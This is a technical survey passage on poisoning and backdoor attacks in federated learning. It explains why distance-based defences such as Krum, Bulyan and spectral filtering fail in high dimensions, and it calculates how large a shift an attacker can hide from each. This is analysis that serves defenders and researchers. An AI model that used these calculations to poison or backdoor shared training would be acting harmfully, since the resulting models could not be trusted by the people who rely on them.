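Tight bunching makes an absolute threshold hard to set. With a million parameters, a limit of $999\sigma$ on the distance from the mean would reject about 92% of benign updates, while a limit of $1{,}001\sigma$ would accept about 92%. In *Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, Zimek, Schubert and Kriegel (2012) warn that the same small change in a distance threshold may have no effect with one number of dimensions but, with another, may determine whether everything or nothing is accepted. They add that the ranking of distances can remain useful when the absolute values are not.

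### The theorem on nearest and farthest neighbours

The result that papers cite most often comes from database research. Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, studied searches for the stored item most similar to a query, such as the image whose list of colour measurements is closest to that of a given image. Let $D_d$ be the distance from a random query to a random data point in $d$ dimensions, and keep the number of data points fixed. The theorem requires that for some power $p > 0$

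$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(D_d^{\,p})}{\left(\mathbb E[D_d^{\,p}]\right)^2} \to 0 \quad \text{as } d \to \infty .$$

Then for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that the farthest point is at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times as far away as the nearest tends to 1.

The proof starts by dividing $D_d^{\,p}$ by its mean, which gives a quantity with mean 1 and a variance that tends to 0, so it converges to 1. Since the number of points is fixed, the smallest and largest of these quantities also converge to 1, and so does their ratio. In the independent Gaussian case with $p = 2$, the variance in the condition is $2/d$, which tends to 0.

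The theorem doesn't give the rate at which distances bunch together as dimensions are added, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations with a million data points and 1,000 queries. When the coordinates were independent and uniform, the ratio of the farthest point's distance to the nearest point's was on the order of ten million in one dimension. It fell to the order of ten in 10 dimensions and to about four in 20.

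Independence is sufficient for the condition but not necessary. In one simulation, each coordinate contained half of the previous one, which made all of them correlated, but the results were almost the same as for independent coordinates. In another, two random numbers determined all the coordinates of a point, and the contrast between near and far stayed at the level of two-dimensional data even in 100 dimensions.

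The theorem has limited implications for poisoned updates for two reasons. It concerns the ratio of distances, and the absolute gap between the nearest and farthest points need not shrink. It also assumes that all the data points come from one distribution, but a poisoned update normally comes from a different distribution than the benign ones. Beyer and colleagues list clustered data as an exception. If a query falls inside a cluster, the points in that cluster are clearly closer than the rest, although picking the nearest one becomes meaningless.

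### A shift of 37.6 standard deviations

Suppose an attacker takes an ordinary benign update with noise $e$ and adds a shift of length $a$ in some direction $v$, where $v$ has length 1. The squared distance from the benign mean becomes

$$\|e + a v\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + 2a\,(v \cdot e) + a^2 .$$

The middle term averages 0, so the shift adds $a^2$ on average. For this to equal one standard deviation of the squared distance, $a^2$ must be $\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}$, and therefore

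$$a = (2d)^{1/4}\,\sigma .$$

For $d = 1{,}000{,}000$, this is $37.6\sigma$. The middle term has a standard deviation of about $75\sigma^2$, which is small compared with the $1{,}414\sigma^2$ standard deviation of squared distances without the shift. The update's distance from the mean rises from about $1{,}000\sigma$ to $1{,}000.7\sigma$. A threshold that wrongly rejects 5% of benign updates would reject only about 26% of updates with this shift.

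The same update is extreme when measured along $v$ alone. The noise in any single direction has standard deviation $\sigma$, so the shift is 37.6 standard deviations. A limit of five standard deviations along $v$ would catch essentially every shifted update and reject fewer than one benign update in a million. The distance score loses this information because it adds the noise from the 999,999 other directions.

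The server can use this information only if it knows which directions to check. If the shift affects one parameter, checking every parameter is enough, because the largest of a million benign noise values is usually only about $5\sigma$. The server can't identify a shift in an arbitrary direction from a single update, because every update lies about $1{,}000\sigma$ from the mean along its own direction. The server then needs more information, such as a record of past updates, several updates that share the shift, or a set of inputs on which the shift does harm.

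Cosine similarity mainly detects shifts along the reference direction. When noise makes up most of an update's length, adding $37.6\sigma$ along the reference changes the cosine by about 0.038, or 38 of its standard deviations, which is easy to detect. The same shift in any of the 999,999 independent directions at right angles to the reference leaves the cosine almost unchanged, so the score misses it.

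The shift an attacker can hide grows slowly with the size of the model. With a billion parameters, a shift of $211\sigma$ would raise the squared distance by one standard deviation. These figures are for an attacker who adds the shift to the ordinary noise. An attacker who chooses every coordinate freely can hide a much larger shift.

### Effective dimension

The coordinates of real updates do not vary independently, because a single difference between two participants' data can change many parameters together. The diagonal of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.

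For any covariance matrix there are $d$ directions at right angles to each other in which the variation is uncorrelated. Write $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ for the variances in these directions. If the noise is Gaussian, the squared distance from the mean is $\lambda_1 z_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d z_d^2$, where each $z_i$ is an independent draw with mean 0 and variance 1. By the same calculation as before, the sum has mean $\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d$ and variance $2(\lambda_1^2 + \dots + \lambda_d^2)$. These two sums of powers are the traces (sums of diagonal entries) of $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^2$, so the relative spread is

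$$\frac{\sqrt{2\,\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{r}}, \qquad r = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)} .$$

The number $r$ is the effective dimension. It equals $d$ when the variation is the same in every direction, and $k$ when the variation is spread equally over only $k$ directions. An update with a million coordinates can have an effective dimension of 100, and its distance from the mean then varies as much as a 100-dimensional vector's would.

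The next table repeats the hidden-shift calculation for three values of the effective dimension. In each row, the shift raises the average squared distance by one standard deviation. The last column applies if the benign variation is spread equally over $r$ directions and the shift lies along one of them.

| Effective dimension $r$ | Relative spread of squared distance | Relative spread of distance | Shift, as a share of the typical distance | Shift, in standard deviations along its own direction |
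|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.07% | 3.8% | 37.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 11.9% | 11.9 |
| 100 | 14% | 7% | 37.6% | 3.8 |

A lower effective dimension weakens concentration but does not make distance better at detecting such shifts. Benign distances vary more, so the threshold has to be looser, and a shift of more than a third of the typical distance can fit under it. The shift is less unusual in its own direction if benign updates vary a lot there, but it can be far more extreme than the last column shows if they hardly vary there. Knowing the effective dimension is not enough to tell which case applies.

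Effective dimension also shows how slow convergence can be in the 1999 theorem. In one of Beyer and colleagues' examples, the coordinates are independent Gaussians with variances $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on. This example satisfies the theorem's condition because $r$ grows without bound. But the sum of the variances grows only like the logarithm of $d$, so at a million coordinates $r$ is just 126 and squared lengths still vary by about 13%.

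The formula $\sqrt{2/r}$ relies on the noise being Gaussian. Suppose half the participants train for longer and send updates with twice as much noise. If the noise is equal in all directions, the covariance $\Sigma$ is also equal in all directions, and $r$ equals $d$. But the distances still fall into two groups, with those in one group about twice as large as those in the other, however large $d$ is. A server that computed $r$ from the covariance and applied the formula would set its threshold far too tightly.

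### When distances stay spread out

*When Is 'Nearest Neighbor' Meaningful* (Durrant and Kabán, 2009) sets out to prove the converse of the 1999 theorem, that if the ratio of farthest to nearest distance tends to 1, then the relative variance tends to 0. Distances therefore stay spread out whenever the relative variance does not tend to 0. The last step of the proof needs an extra assumption, because rare but very large values can keep a variance large even when nearly all values agree. Gaussian data satisfy this assumption, and with $p = 2$ their relative variance is $2/r$, so distances concentrate exactly when the effective dimension $r$ grows without limit.

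Durrant and Kabán applied the result to data in which a few hidden factors influence many coordinates. In the simplest case there is one factor $y$, and coordinate $i$ equals $a_i y$ plus independent noise. The relative variance of the squared length then tends to

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y^2)}{\left(\mathbb E[y^2] + \dfrac{\text{total noise variance}}{\sum_i a_i^2}\right)^2} .$$

If $y$ and the noise in each coordinate have variance 1 and every $a_i$ is 1, the limit is $2/(1+1)^2 = 0.5$. This corresponds to an effective dimension of 4, even with a million coordinates. In a federated system, the factor $y$ might be the share of one class in a participant's data, if changing that share moves most parameters together.

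The factor keeps the effective dimension low only if it affects enough of the coordinates. If it affects only 10% of them, the effective dimension rises to about 121, and if it affects 1%, to about 10,000. In a simulation, Durrant and Kabán found that adding "irrelevant" coordinates, which contain only independent noise, made distances concentrate.

Whether distances concentrate depends less on the number of factors than on how they overlap. Durrant and Kabán increased the number of factors along with the number of coordinates, and distances still did not concentrate. They had drawn all the coefficients at random from between 0 and 3, and because none was negative, one direction dominated the variation and the effective dimension stayed near 2. Adding more factors did produce concentration when the factors were independent and acted in directions at right angles to each other.

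Two real datasets show that the raw number of coordinates is a poor guide to how closely distances bunch together. In a set of tumour samples with 9,857 gene measurements each, the squared distance from any sample to at least half of the others was no more than 1.67 times the squared distance to its nearest neighbour. Distances between research papers, represented by counts of 13,649 words, were spread much more widely. The two sets also differ in size and in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation.

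### What federated-learning papers infer from the curse

Zhang and colleagues motivate FL-OA, their scheme with an outside auditor, by a simulation of the curse. They plot

$$R(d) = \log \frac{D_{\max}(d) - D_{\min}(d)}{D_{\min}(d)},$$

where $D_{\max}$ and $D_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest distances between pairs of points, and find that $R(d)$ falls as $d$ grows. They state neither the distribution of the points nor their number, so it is unclear whether the coordinates were independent. Independent coordinates would certainly produce a falling curve. For 100 updates with independent Gaussian noise, the largest and smallest of the 4,950 pairwise distances would differ by about $7\sigma$ at any large $d$. Relative to the smallest distance, this is about 5% for 10,000 parameters and 0.5% for a million.

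Zhang and colleagues describe the curse as a decrease in the maximum difference between two vectors. In this example, the distances grow while the absolute difference between the largest and smallest stays the same, so only the relative difference decreases. Dividing all the distances by the same number doesn't change their ranking.

The simulation also doesn't explain why FL-OA's remedy should work. The auditor compares only the 30% of parameters that look most important, which is still at least 6 million in the paper's network of more than 20 million. If coordinates were independent, this would increase the relative spread of distances by a factor of only $\sqrt{1/0.3} \approx 1.8$. Removing 70% of the parameters therefore does little to reduce concentration, so any large benefit must come from which parameters the auditor keeps.

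Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning*, conclude from the curse of dimensionality that Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates without squaring them, is better than Euclidean distance. They measure how well a distance discriminates by the gap between its largest and smallest values, and prove that the Manhattan gap grows faster than the Euclidean gap by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Their proof uses an earlier lemma on how fast these gaps grow, which they state for an arbitrary distribution. The lemma fails when all coordinates are equal, so it needs something like independence.

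Even with independent coordinates, the larger gap is mostly a change of units. The absolute value of Gaussian noise averages $0.80\sigma$ with a standard deviation of $0.60\sigma$, which gives these figures for a million coordinates:

| Distance from the benign mean | Average | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | $798{,}000\sigma$ | $603\sigma$ | 0.076% |
| Euclidean | $1{,}000\sigma$ | $0.71\sigma$ | 0.071% |

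The Manhattan distance grows with $d$, but its standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt d$. Its relative spread therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$, as it does for Euclidean distance. Huang and colleagues cite the theorem of Beyer and colleagues against Euclidean distance, but it applies to both distances.

Manhattan distance is also no better than squared Euclidean distance at detecting the hidden shift. The $37.6\sigma$ shift raises the Manhattan distance by only 0.06 standard deviations if it affects a single coordinate, and by 0.94 if it is spread evenly over all the coordinates. It raises the squared Euclidean distance by one standard deviation in both cases. The result could differ if the benign noise had many extreme values, since squaring gives these more weight.

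The defence cancels this supposed advantage by whitening its three scores (Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and cosine) before combining them. Whitening rescales the scores according to how they vary across participants, so multiplying any one of them by $\sqrt d$, or by any other constant, would not change the result. Huang and colleagues report good results, including a backdoor success rate of 3.06% against one particularly stealthy attack. Combining different scores may have contributed to those results, but the growth of the Manhattan gap cannot explain them.

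### Late in training

Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CHG*, apply concentration to the end of training. They argue that defences based on distance or cosine similarity suffer a "Late-stage Failure", because updates shrink towards zero as the model converges and benign and hostile ones become indistinguishable. They explicitly assume that the coordinates of a late benign update are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ that tends to 0.

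In the argument about Krum, the hostile update has about the same length as a benign one, $\sigma_t\sqrt d$. Its squared distance to a benign update then averages $2d\sigma_t^2$, which is also the average between two benign updates. Krum's scores are sums of these distances, so they do little to distinguish the hostile update from benign ones.

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't depend on the updates shrinking. If every update became ten times shorter, all distances would fall by the same factor, all cosines would stay the same, and Krum would select the same participant. The result does depend on the hostile update being as long as a benign one and on the benign updates having no common direction. The second assumption may well become more accurate late in training, when the shared part of the updates fades and the noise remains. Shrinking does matter if the server keeps an absolute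 threshold from an early round, because that threshold becomes looser relative to the updates.

Che and colleagues also argue that the cosine to the average update becomes as likely to be negative as positive, for benign and hostile updates alike. But the average in their filter includes the update being tested. If $K$ participants send independent noise of equal length, each update has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt K$ to the average. For ten participants and a million parameters, this is 0.316, with a spread of about 0.001, so a filter that rejects negative cosines would accept every update. The hostile updates do get through, as Che and colleagues predict, but because all the cosines are positive.

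The paper's third argument is about a filter that looks for the main directions of variation. It gives the hostile update a total length of at most $\sigma_t$, the typical noise in one coordinate, so the benign vectors would be about $\sqrt d$ times as long. Under the paper's own model, a server that checked for unusually short vectors would find the hostile one.

Existing defences did perform badly in the experiments. Ten participants trained a small network to classify photographs, and two of them labelled dogs as cats. From round 21 to round 50, the attack's average success rate was 47.1% with plain averaging, 42.0% with Multi-Krum and 50.8% with FLTrust. The theory assumes that poisoned updates match benign ones in length, but these attackers changed only their labels, which does not guarantee a match.

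As evidence for the mechanism, Che and colleagues map the updates in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method designed to keep similar items close together. The hostile updates are separate from the benign ones in round 5 but overlap with them in round 45. Because t-SNE distorts distances, the map can't show whether concentration caused the overlap.

### When concentration helps detection

The same calculations show that a whole-vector score can be very sensitive. If benign updates have an average length of $1{,}000\sigma$ with a standard deviation of $0.7\sigma$, an update 1% longer than average is about 14 standard deviations above the mean. In a three-dimensional model, a length 1% above average would be unremarkable.

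In *A survey on unsupervised outlier detection in high-dimensional numerical data* (2012), Zimek and colleagues object that researchers group different problems under the name "curse of dimensionality". In their tutorial on the same subject, they write that "The concentration effect per se is not the main problem". They drew 100,000 points with independent Gaussian coordinates and added one outlier $2\sigma$ from the mean in every coordinate. The outlier stood out more as they added dimensions.

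The outlier's squared distance from the mean is $4d\sigma^2$, compared with an average of $d\sigma^2$ for the other points, so it exceeds the average by $3d\sigma^2/(\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}) \approx 2.1\sqrt d$ standard deviations. The gap is 2.1 standard deviations in one dimension, 21 in 100 dimensions and 67 in 1,000.

Zimek and colleagues then kept the number of dimensions at 100 and varied how many of the outlier's coordinates were unusual, drawing the rest from the ordinary distribution. They found that irrelevant coordinates can mask an outlier. An outlier with five unusual coordinates would have a squared distance only about one standard deviation above the average.

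Whether more parameters help or hurt therefore depends on how many of them the attack changes. Suppose it shifts $k$ coordinates by $s$ each, on top of the ordinary noise. The squared distance rises by

$$\frac{k s^2}{\sigma^2\sqrt{2d}}$$

standard deviations. If $k$ grows in proportion to $d$, detection becomes easier as the model grows. If $k$ stays fixed, it becomes harder, and the dividing line is growth in proportion to $\sqrt d$. With a million parameters and shifts of $1\sigma$, changing 1,414 parameters, or 0.14% of the total, raises the squared distance by one standard deviation. Changing 20,000 raises it by 14.

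Concentration can also make groups easier to tell apart. Suppose the attackers' updates have the same noise as the benign ones, but their mean is $200\sigma$ from the benign mean. Two updates from the same group are about $1{,}414\sigma$ apart, and two from different groups are about $1{,}428\sigma$ apart. The difference is only 1%, but it is 14 times the standard deviation of a single distance, so each update's nearest neighbour would almost certainly come from its own group. If the means were only $37.6\sigma$ apart, the difference would be half a standard deviation, and individual distances would be weak evidence of which group an update came from.

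These sharp tests work only if the lengths of benign updates are that consistent. With an effective dimension of 100, the lengths vary by about 7%, so an update that is 1% longer than average is only 0.14 standard deviations above the mean. Differences in how long participants train can add much more variation. Even when the lengths bunch tightly, the attacker can shorten the whole update by 1% to match the ordinary length.

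## Worst-case bounds: how far accepted updates can move the average

In a model with a million parameters, an attacker who adds a shift to an ordinary noisy update can hide a shift of about $37.6\sigma$. An attacker who chooses every coordinate can hide a far larger one, because distance doesn't show whether two vectors differ a little on every coordinate or a lot on only one, a question El Mhamdi and colleagues raised.

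### The leeway in a single coordinate

Suppose again that each benign update is a common mean plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The poisoned update equals the mean exactly, with no noise, except that one coordinate is higher by $\gamma$. Its squared distance to a benign update averages $d\sigma^2 + \gamma^2$. Two benign updates both carry noise, so the squared distance between them averages $2d\sigma^2$. The poisoned update is therefore as close to the benign ones as they are to each other as long as

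$$d\sigma^2 + \gamma^2 \le 2d\sigma^2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma \le \sigma\sqrt d .$$

With a million parameters, $\gamma$ can reach $1{,}000\sigma$ in a coordinate where a benign value would almost never deviate by more than $5\sigma$. Such a large change is possible because the malicious update leaves out the usual noise. An update with ordinary noise is already at the distance limit, which explains why the earlier figure was so much smaller.

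The calculation assumes that the attacker knows the benign mean. El Mhamdi and colleagues let their attacker see every benign update, but note that an independent estimate of the mean may be enough. Averaging ten noisy samples leaves a tenth of the noise variance, which reduces the leeway only from $1{,}000\sigma$ to $949\sigma$.

Switching to Manhattan distance allows an even larger shift. Two benign updates differ by an average of $1.13\sigma$ per coordinate, while a benign update differs from the mean by an average of $0.80\sigma$. An attacker who starts at the mean can add up this $0.33\sigma$ gap over all million coordinates and shift a single coordinate by the total, about $330{,}000\sigma$.

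Colluding attackers gain more room under Krum, which keeps the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours. If all $f$ attackers send the same vector, each has $f - 1$ neighbours at distance zero and only $n - 2f - 1$ benign ones to count. Krum then prefers the poisoned vector as long as

$$(n - 2f - 1)(d\sigma^2 + \gamma^2) < (n - f - 2)\,2d\sigma^2, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \gamma < \sigma\sqrt{d\,\frac{n-3}{n-2f-1}} .$$

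A single attacker can shift an update by up to $\sigma\sqrt d$, as before. With 18 attackers among 39 participants, the most that Krum's assumptions allow, the limit rises to $4{,}243\sigma$ for a million parameters. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a rougher approximation and also find that the limit grows in proportion to $\sqrt{fd}$, where $f$ is the number of attackers and $d$ the number of parameters. Since Krum keeps only one update, the whole shift goes into the shared model.

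### What the leeway did to training

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested this on two small networks. One had about 80,000 parameters and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the other had a million and classified small photographs from CIFAR-10. Close to half of the participants were hostile (27 of 57 for the digits and 18 of 39 for the photographs). All honest participants drew their examples from the same data, so their updates differed only through random sampling.

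On the photographs, the attack continued throughout training. After 1,000 rounds, Krum's accuracy was 33% lower than that of a plain average of benign updates. A second rule, which picks the update with the smallest total distance to the others, produced no useful model. On the digits, the attack stopped after 50 rounds, but the models trained with either rule had still not recovered 950 rounds later.

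These results are consistent with the proof that training with Krum converges. The proof shows that training approaches a point where the gradient of the loss is zero, but a neural network's loss has many such points, and some of them correspond to useless models. A large change in one coordinate can move the network into a region that ordinary training doesn't leave.

The outcome depended on the learning rate, which scales each training step. With 9 hostile participants out of 39, both rules still failed on the digits at a learning rate of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack, but training was slower than necessary.

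A third distance-based rule, Brute, kept its accuracy in the main runs. It finds the $n - f$ updates that lie closest together and averages them. The comparison was somewhat tilted in Brute's favor because its participants computed each update from 256 images, against 83 or 128 for the other rules. Larger batches reduce the noise in benign updates, which limits how far an attacker can move the average. When El Mhamdi and colleagues raised the learning rate on the photographs from 0.1 to 0.5, Brute failed too. Brute is also impractical because, with 57 participants, 27 of them attackers, it has to compare about $1.4 \times 10^{16}$ groups. At a billion groups a second, that would take more than five months per round.

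### Bulyan's check of each coordinate

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed a remedy, Bulyan, which adds a coordinate-by-coordinate check to a rule such as Krum. It needs $n \ge 4f + 3$ participants, so attackers must make up less than a quarter of the total. With 39 participants and $f = 9$, it works like this:

1. Krum selects an update, and the server moves it to a separate list. The server repeats this until the list holds $n - 2f = 21$ updates. At most 9 of them are hostile, so at least 12 are benign.
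2. For each coordinate, the server finds the median of the 21 values.
3. It averages the $n - 4f = 3$ values closest to that median and uses the result as the coordinate of the combined update.

Bulyan's third step discards any value $1{,}000\sigma$ from the rest. In tests with 30 honest and 9 hostile participants, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest updates, while Krum did not. Bulyan's running time grows as $n^2 d$, like Krum's. Without any attack, it learned slightly more slowly than plain averaging, but the difference was small once each update was computed from at least 24 digit images or 36 photographs.

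The paper describes Bulyan as reducing the leeway from order $\sqrt d$ to order $1/\sqrt d$. The second figure is relative to the spread of whole benign vectors, which is $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $\sigma$ is the noise in one coordinate. Measured in units of $\sigma$, Bulyan cuts the leeway from $1{,}000\sigma$ to a small multiple of $\sigma$. This is a large improvement, but the limit applies to each coordinate separately, and an attacker can shift all of them at once.

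Suppose the nine hostile values lie on the high side. The median of the 21 is then the second-highest of the 12 benign values, which for Gaussian noise averages $1.1\sigma$ above the mean. Shifting each of a million coordinates by that much moves the average a total distance of about $1{,}100\sigma$. Krum's ranking would not stop this at the outset, because the formula above allows nine identical attackers among 39 a distance of $1{,}340\sigma$ in any direction. Bulyan prevents an enormous change to one coordinate, but not small changes to many coordinates that serve the same purpose. El Mhamdi and colleagues tested it only against their own attack, which makes one enormous change.

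### Weak and strong bounds

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data is corrupted, measures this loss of accuracy as a bias, which is the distance between the server's combined update and the mean of the benign updates. Its bounds on the bias hold for every attack by a hostile share $\varepsilon$ of the participants. They are multiples of the benign spread, defined as the standard deviation in the direction in which benign updates vary most. This spread equals $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the benign updates' covariance matrix.

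Some bias is unavoidable because the server cannot distinguish attackers from honest people with unusual data. Benign values with a standard deviation of about $\sigma$ can include a share $\varepsilon$ that lies $\sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon$ from the rest, since such a group adds about $\varepsilon \cdot \sigma^2/\varepsilon = \sigma^2$ to the variance. The group moves the average by $\varepsilon \cdot \sigma/\sqrt\varepsilon = \sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma$. If 10% of participants are hostile, no rule can therefore guarantee a bias much below $0.32\sigma$ without further assumptions about the benign updates.

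*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) sorts aggregation rules by how close they come to this limit. "Strong" rules, which include spectral filtering, have a bias of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times the benign spread, while "weak" rules have a bias of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}$ times the spread. With 10% hostile participants ($\varepsilon = 0.1$) and a million parameters ($d = 10^6$), the multiplier is 0.32 for strong rules and 316 for weak ones, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

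The weak group includes the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Both treat each coordinate separately, so an attacker can move every coordinate by about $\sqrt\varepsilon\,\sigma$, and over $d$ coordinates these errors combine to a length of $\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\,\sigma$. With Gaussian noise the error is smaller but still grows with $\sqrt d$. If attackers control 10% of the values and place them all on one side, the median moves by $0.14\sigma$ in each coordinate, or $140\sigma$ in total over a million coordinates.

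The geometric median is also weak, although it uses whole vectors. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, so each update pulls on it with equal force, however far away it lies. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the updates lies very far away in one direction and has pulled the geometric median a distance $t$ from the benign mean. Each benign update is then about $\sqrt{d\sigma^2 + t^2}$ away, mostly because of its own noise, and only a fraction $t/\sqrt{d\sigma^2 + t^2}$ of its force pulls back towards the mean. The forces balance when

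$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\frac{t}{\sqrt{d\sigma^2 + t^2}} = \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon}}\;\sigma\sqrt d .$$

When 10% of updates are hostile and the model has a million parameters, $t$ is $112\sigma$, all in a direction the attacker chooses. Benign updates outnumber hostile ones nine to one, but because of noise, almost all of their magnitude is perpendicular to that direction.

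*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) expresses the same division through the covariance matrix. For strong rules, the squared bias is at most a constant times the matrix's largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$. For the median and trimmed mean, the bound contains the trace, which is the sum of the variances of all $d$ coordinates and can be up to $d$ times as large as $\lambda_{\max}$.

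The trace equals the number of parameters times $\lambda_{\max}$ only in the extreme case where benign updates vary equally in every direction. If they vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, the trace is 100 times $\lambda_{\max}$, even in a model with a million parameters. The weak bound on the bias is then ten times the strong one, instead of the thousand times it would be in the extreme case.

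### Spectral filtering, step by step

Spectral filtering relies on the fact that attackers can't move the average without increasing the variance. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the updates is shifted by $\delta$ along some direction. The average moves by $\varepsilon\delta$. The hostile updates now lie $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$ from it on one side and the benign ones $\varepsilon\delta$ on the other, which adds

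$$\varepsilon\,(1-\varepsilon)^2\delta^2 + (1-\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^2\delta^2 = \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\delta^2$$

to the variance along that direction. A bias of $b = \varepsilon\delta$ therefore costs the attackers $b^2(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ in extra variance. If the server tolerates at most $\sigma^2$ of extra variance in any direction, the bias is at most $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)}$, or a third of $\sigma$ when 10% are hostile. This is the source of the $\sqrt\varepsilon$ in the strong bound.

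An early form of the filter appeared in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017). A common randomized version repeats the following steps:

1. The server computes the average and the covariance matrix of the remaining updates.
2. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most, the leading eigenvector of that matrix.
3. If the variance in this direction is below a threshold, it stops and returns the average. The threshold is a multiple of the benign variance, usually between about 4.5 and 9 times.
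4. Otherwise it measures how far each update lies from the average along this direction.
5. It removes each update with a probability proportional to that distance. The farthest update always goes.

Suppose 10 of 100 updates are hostile and shifted by $10\sigma$ in the same direction, and the model has few enough parameters for $\sigma^2$ to be a good estimate of the variance in every direction. The average moves by $\sigma$, and the variance along the shift rises from $\sigma^2$ to $10\sigma^2$. The hostile updates lie about $9\sigma$ from the average and the benign ones about $1\sigma$ on the other side. One pass removes, on average, eight or nine of the hostile updates and about ten of the ninety benign ones. The server must find the direction again in each pass because attackers can place different updates along different directions.

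The threshold is a practical difficulty, because the server has to know the benign variance in advance. Allouah and colleagues avoid it in a version called CAF, which requires only an upper limit $f$ on the number of attackers. CAF lowers the weight of each update in proportion to its *squared* distance along the leading direction. In the example above, a typical benign update would lose only about 2% of its weight in the first pass and a typical hostile one about three quarters. CAF continues until the total weight is below $n - 2f$, and then returns the weighted average from the pass with the smallest leading variance. Its squared bias is at most

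$$\frac{6f}{n-f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2 \lambda_{\max},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is now the largest variance among the benign updates actually received. With 10 attackers among 100 participants, the bias is at most 0.92 times the benign spread.

For a model with a million parameters, the covariance matrix has $10^{12}$ entries, so computing it directly is far too slow. Practical versions therefore split the coordinates into blocks and filtered each block separately. Choudhary and colleagues showed that an attacker could then bias every block a little, restoring the $\sqrt d$ factor.

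### Fewer updates than parameters

The multiplier in the strong bound, which papers describe as independent of dimension, does not depend on $d$, but the benign spread it multiplies may. The filter measures this spread from the updates it receives, and a server normally receives far fewer updates than the model has parameters.

Suppose all $n$ updates are benign, with independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. Along any direction fixed in advance, their variance is about $\sigma^2$. But the filter picks its direction after seeing the updates, and chooses the one in which they happen to vary most. By a standard result in random matrix theory, the variance there is close to

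$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \sqrt{d/n}\right)^2 .$$

For 100 updates and a million parameters, this is about $10{,}200\sigma^2$. It is this large because each noise vector has length $1{,}000\sigma$, and in so many dimensions the vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Each update alone contributes $(1{,}000\sigma)^2/100 = 10{,}000\sigma^2$ to the variance along its own noise vector. The measured benign spread is therefore about $101\sigma$ instead of $\sigma$. To bring it down to $1.1\sigma$, the server would need 100 times as many updates as parameters, or 100 million.

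Having few benign updates limits the possible advantage of strong rules over weak ones. The deviations of $m$ benign updates from their mean span at most $m - 1$ directions, so the trace of their covariance matrix is at most $m - 1$ times $\lambda_{\max}$. With 90 benign updates, replacing the trace with $\lambda_{\max}$ can therefore improve the bound on the bias by a factor of at most $\sqrt{89} \approx 9.4$, well short of $\sqrt d = 1{,}000$.

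The convergence theorem of Allouah and colleagues depends on dimension in the same way. In their setting, participants add random noise to each update for privacy, and the effect of this noise in the bound grows with a factor $1 + d/(n - f)$. Replacing CAF with the trimmed mean worsens their final guarantee by a factor of $n$, not $d$.

A large noise level also hides attacks. Suppose ten of the 100 updates share a shift $\delta$ in addition to ordinary noise. Random matrix theory shows that the direction of greatest variance starts to reveal the shift only when $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2$ exceeds $\sigma^2\sqrt{d/n}$, which here requires a $\delta$ of about $33\sigma$. Below this sharp threshold, that direction is almost pure noise and the filter removes updates more or less at random. Pooling 100 updates therefore does little better than the distance score of a single update, which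 is unreliable for shifts up to about $37.6\sigma$.

The filter does much better against the large single-coordinate shift. If ten attackers all raise the same coordinate by $1{,}000\sigma$, they add $90{,}000\sigma^2$ to the variance along it, about nine times the noise level, and the filter will find them. But it can miss a lone attacker. Every benign update lies $1{,}000\sigma$ from the mean in its own random direction, and the poisoned update lies the same distance from the mean along one coordinate. Up to random fluctuation, the distances and angles between updates are what they would be if all hundred updates were benign.

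Spectral filtering depends only on those distances and angles, because rotating all the updates together would not change which ones it removes. No rule of this kind can single out the lone attacker in one round. Checking individual coordinates, as Bulyan does, would expose the attacker immediately, since the other 99 values lie within a few $\sigma$ of each other. Spectral filtering still allows much less damage than Krum, because the server averages the poisoned update with 99 others, so the coordinate moves by $10\sigma$ instead of $1{,}000\sigma$.

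This analysis assumes equal noise in every direction. If benign updates vary equally in only 100 directions, the formula applies with 100 in place of $d$. The measured variance for 100 updates is then only about four times the true variance, and the strong bound is nearly as tight as it appears. The protection spectral filtering can guarantee therefore depends heavily on the effective dimension of benign updates.

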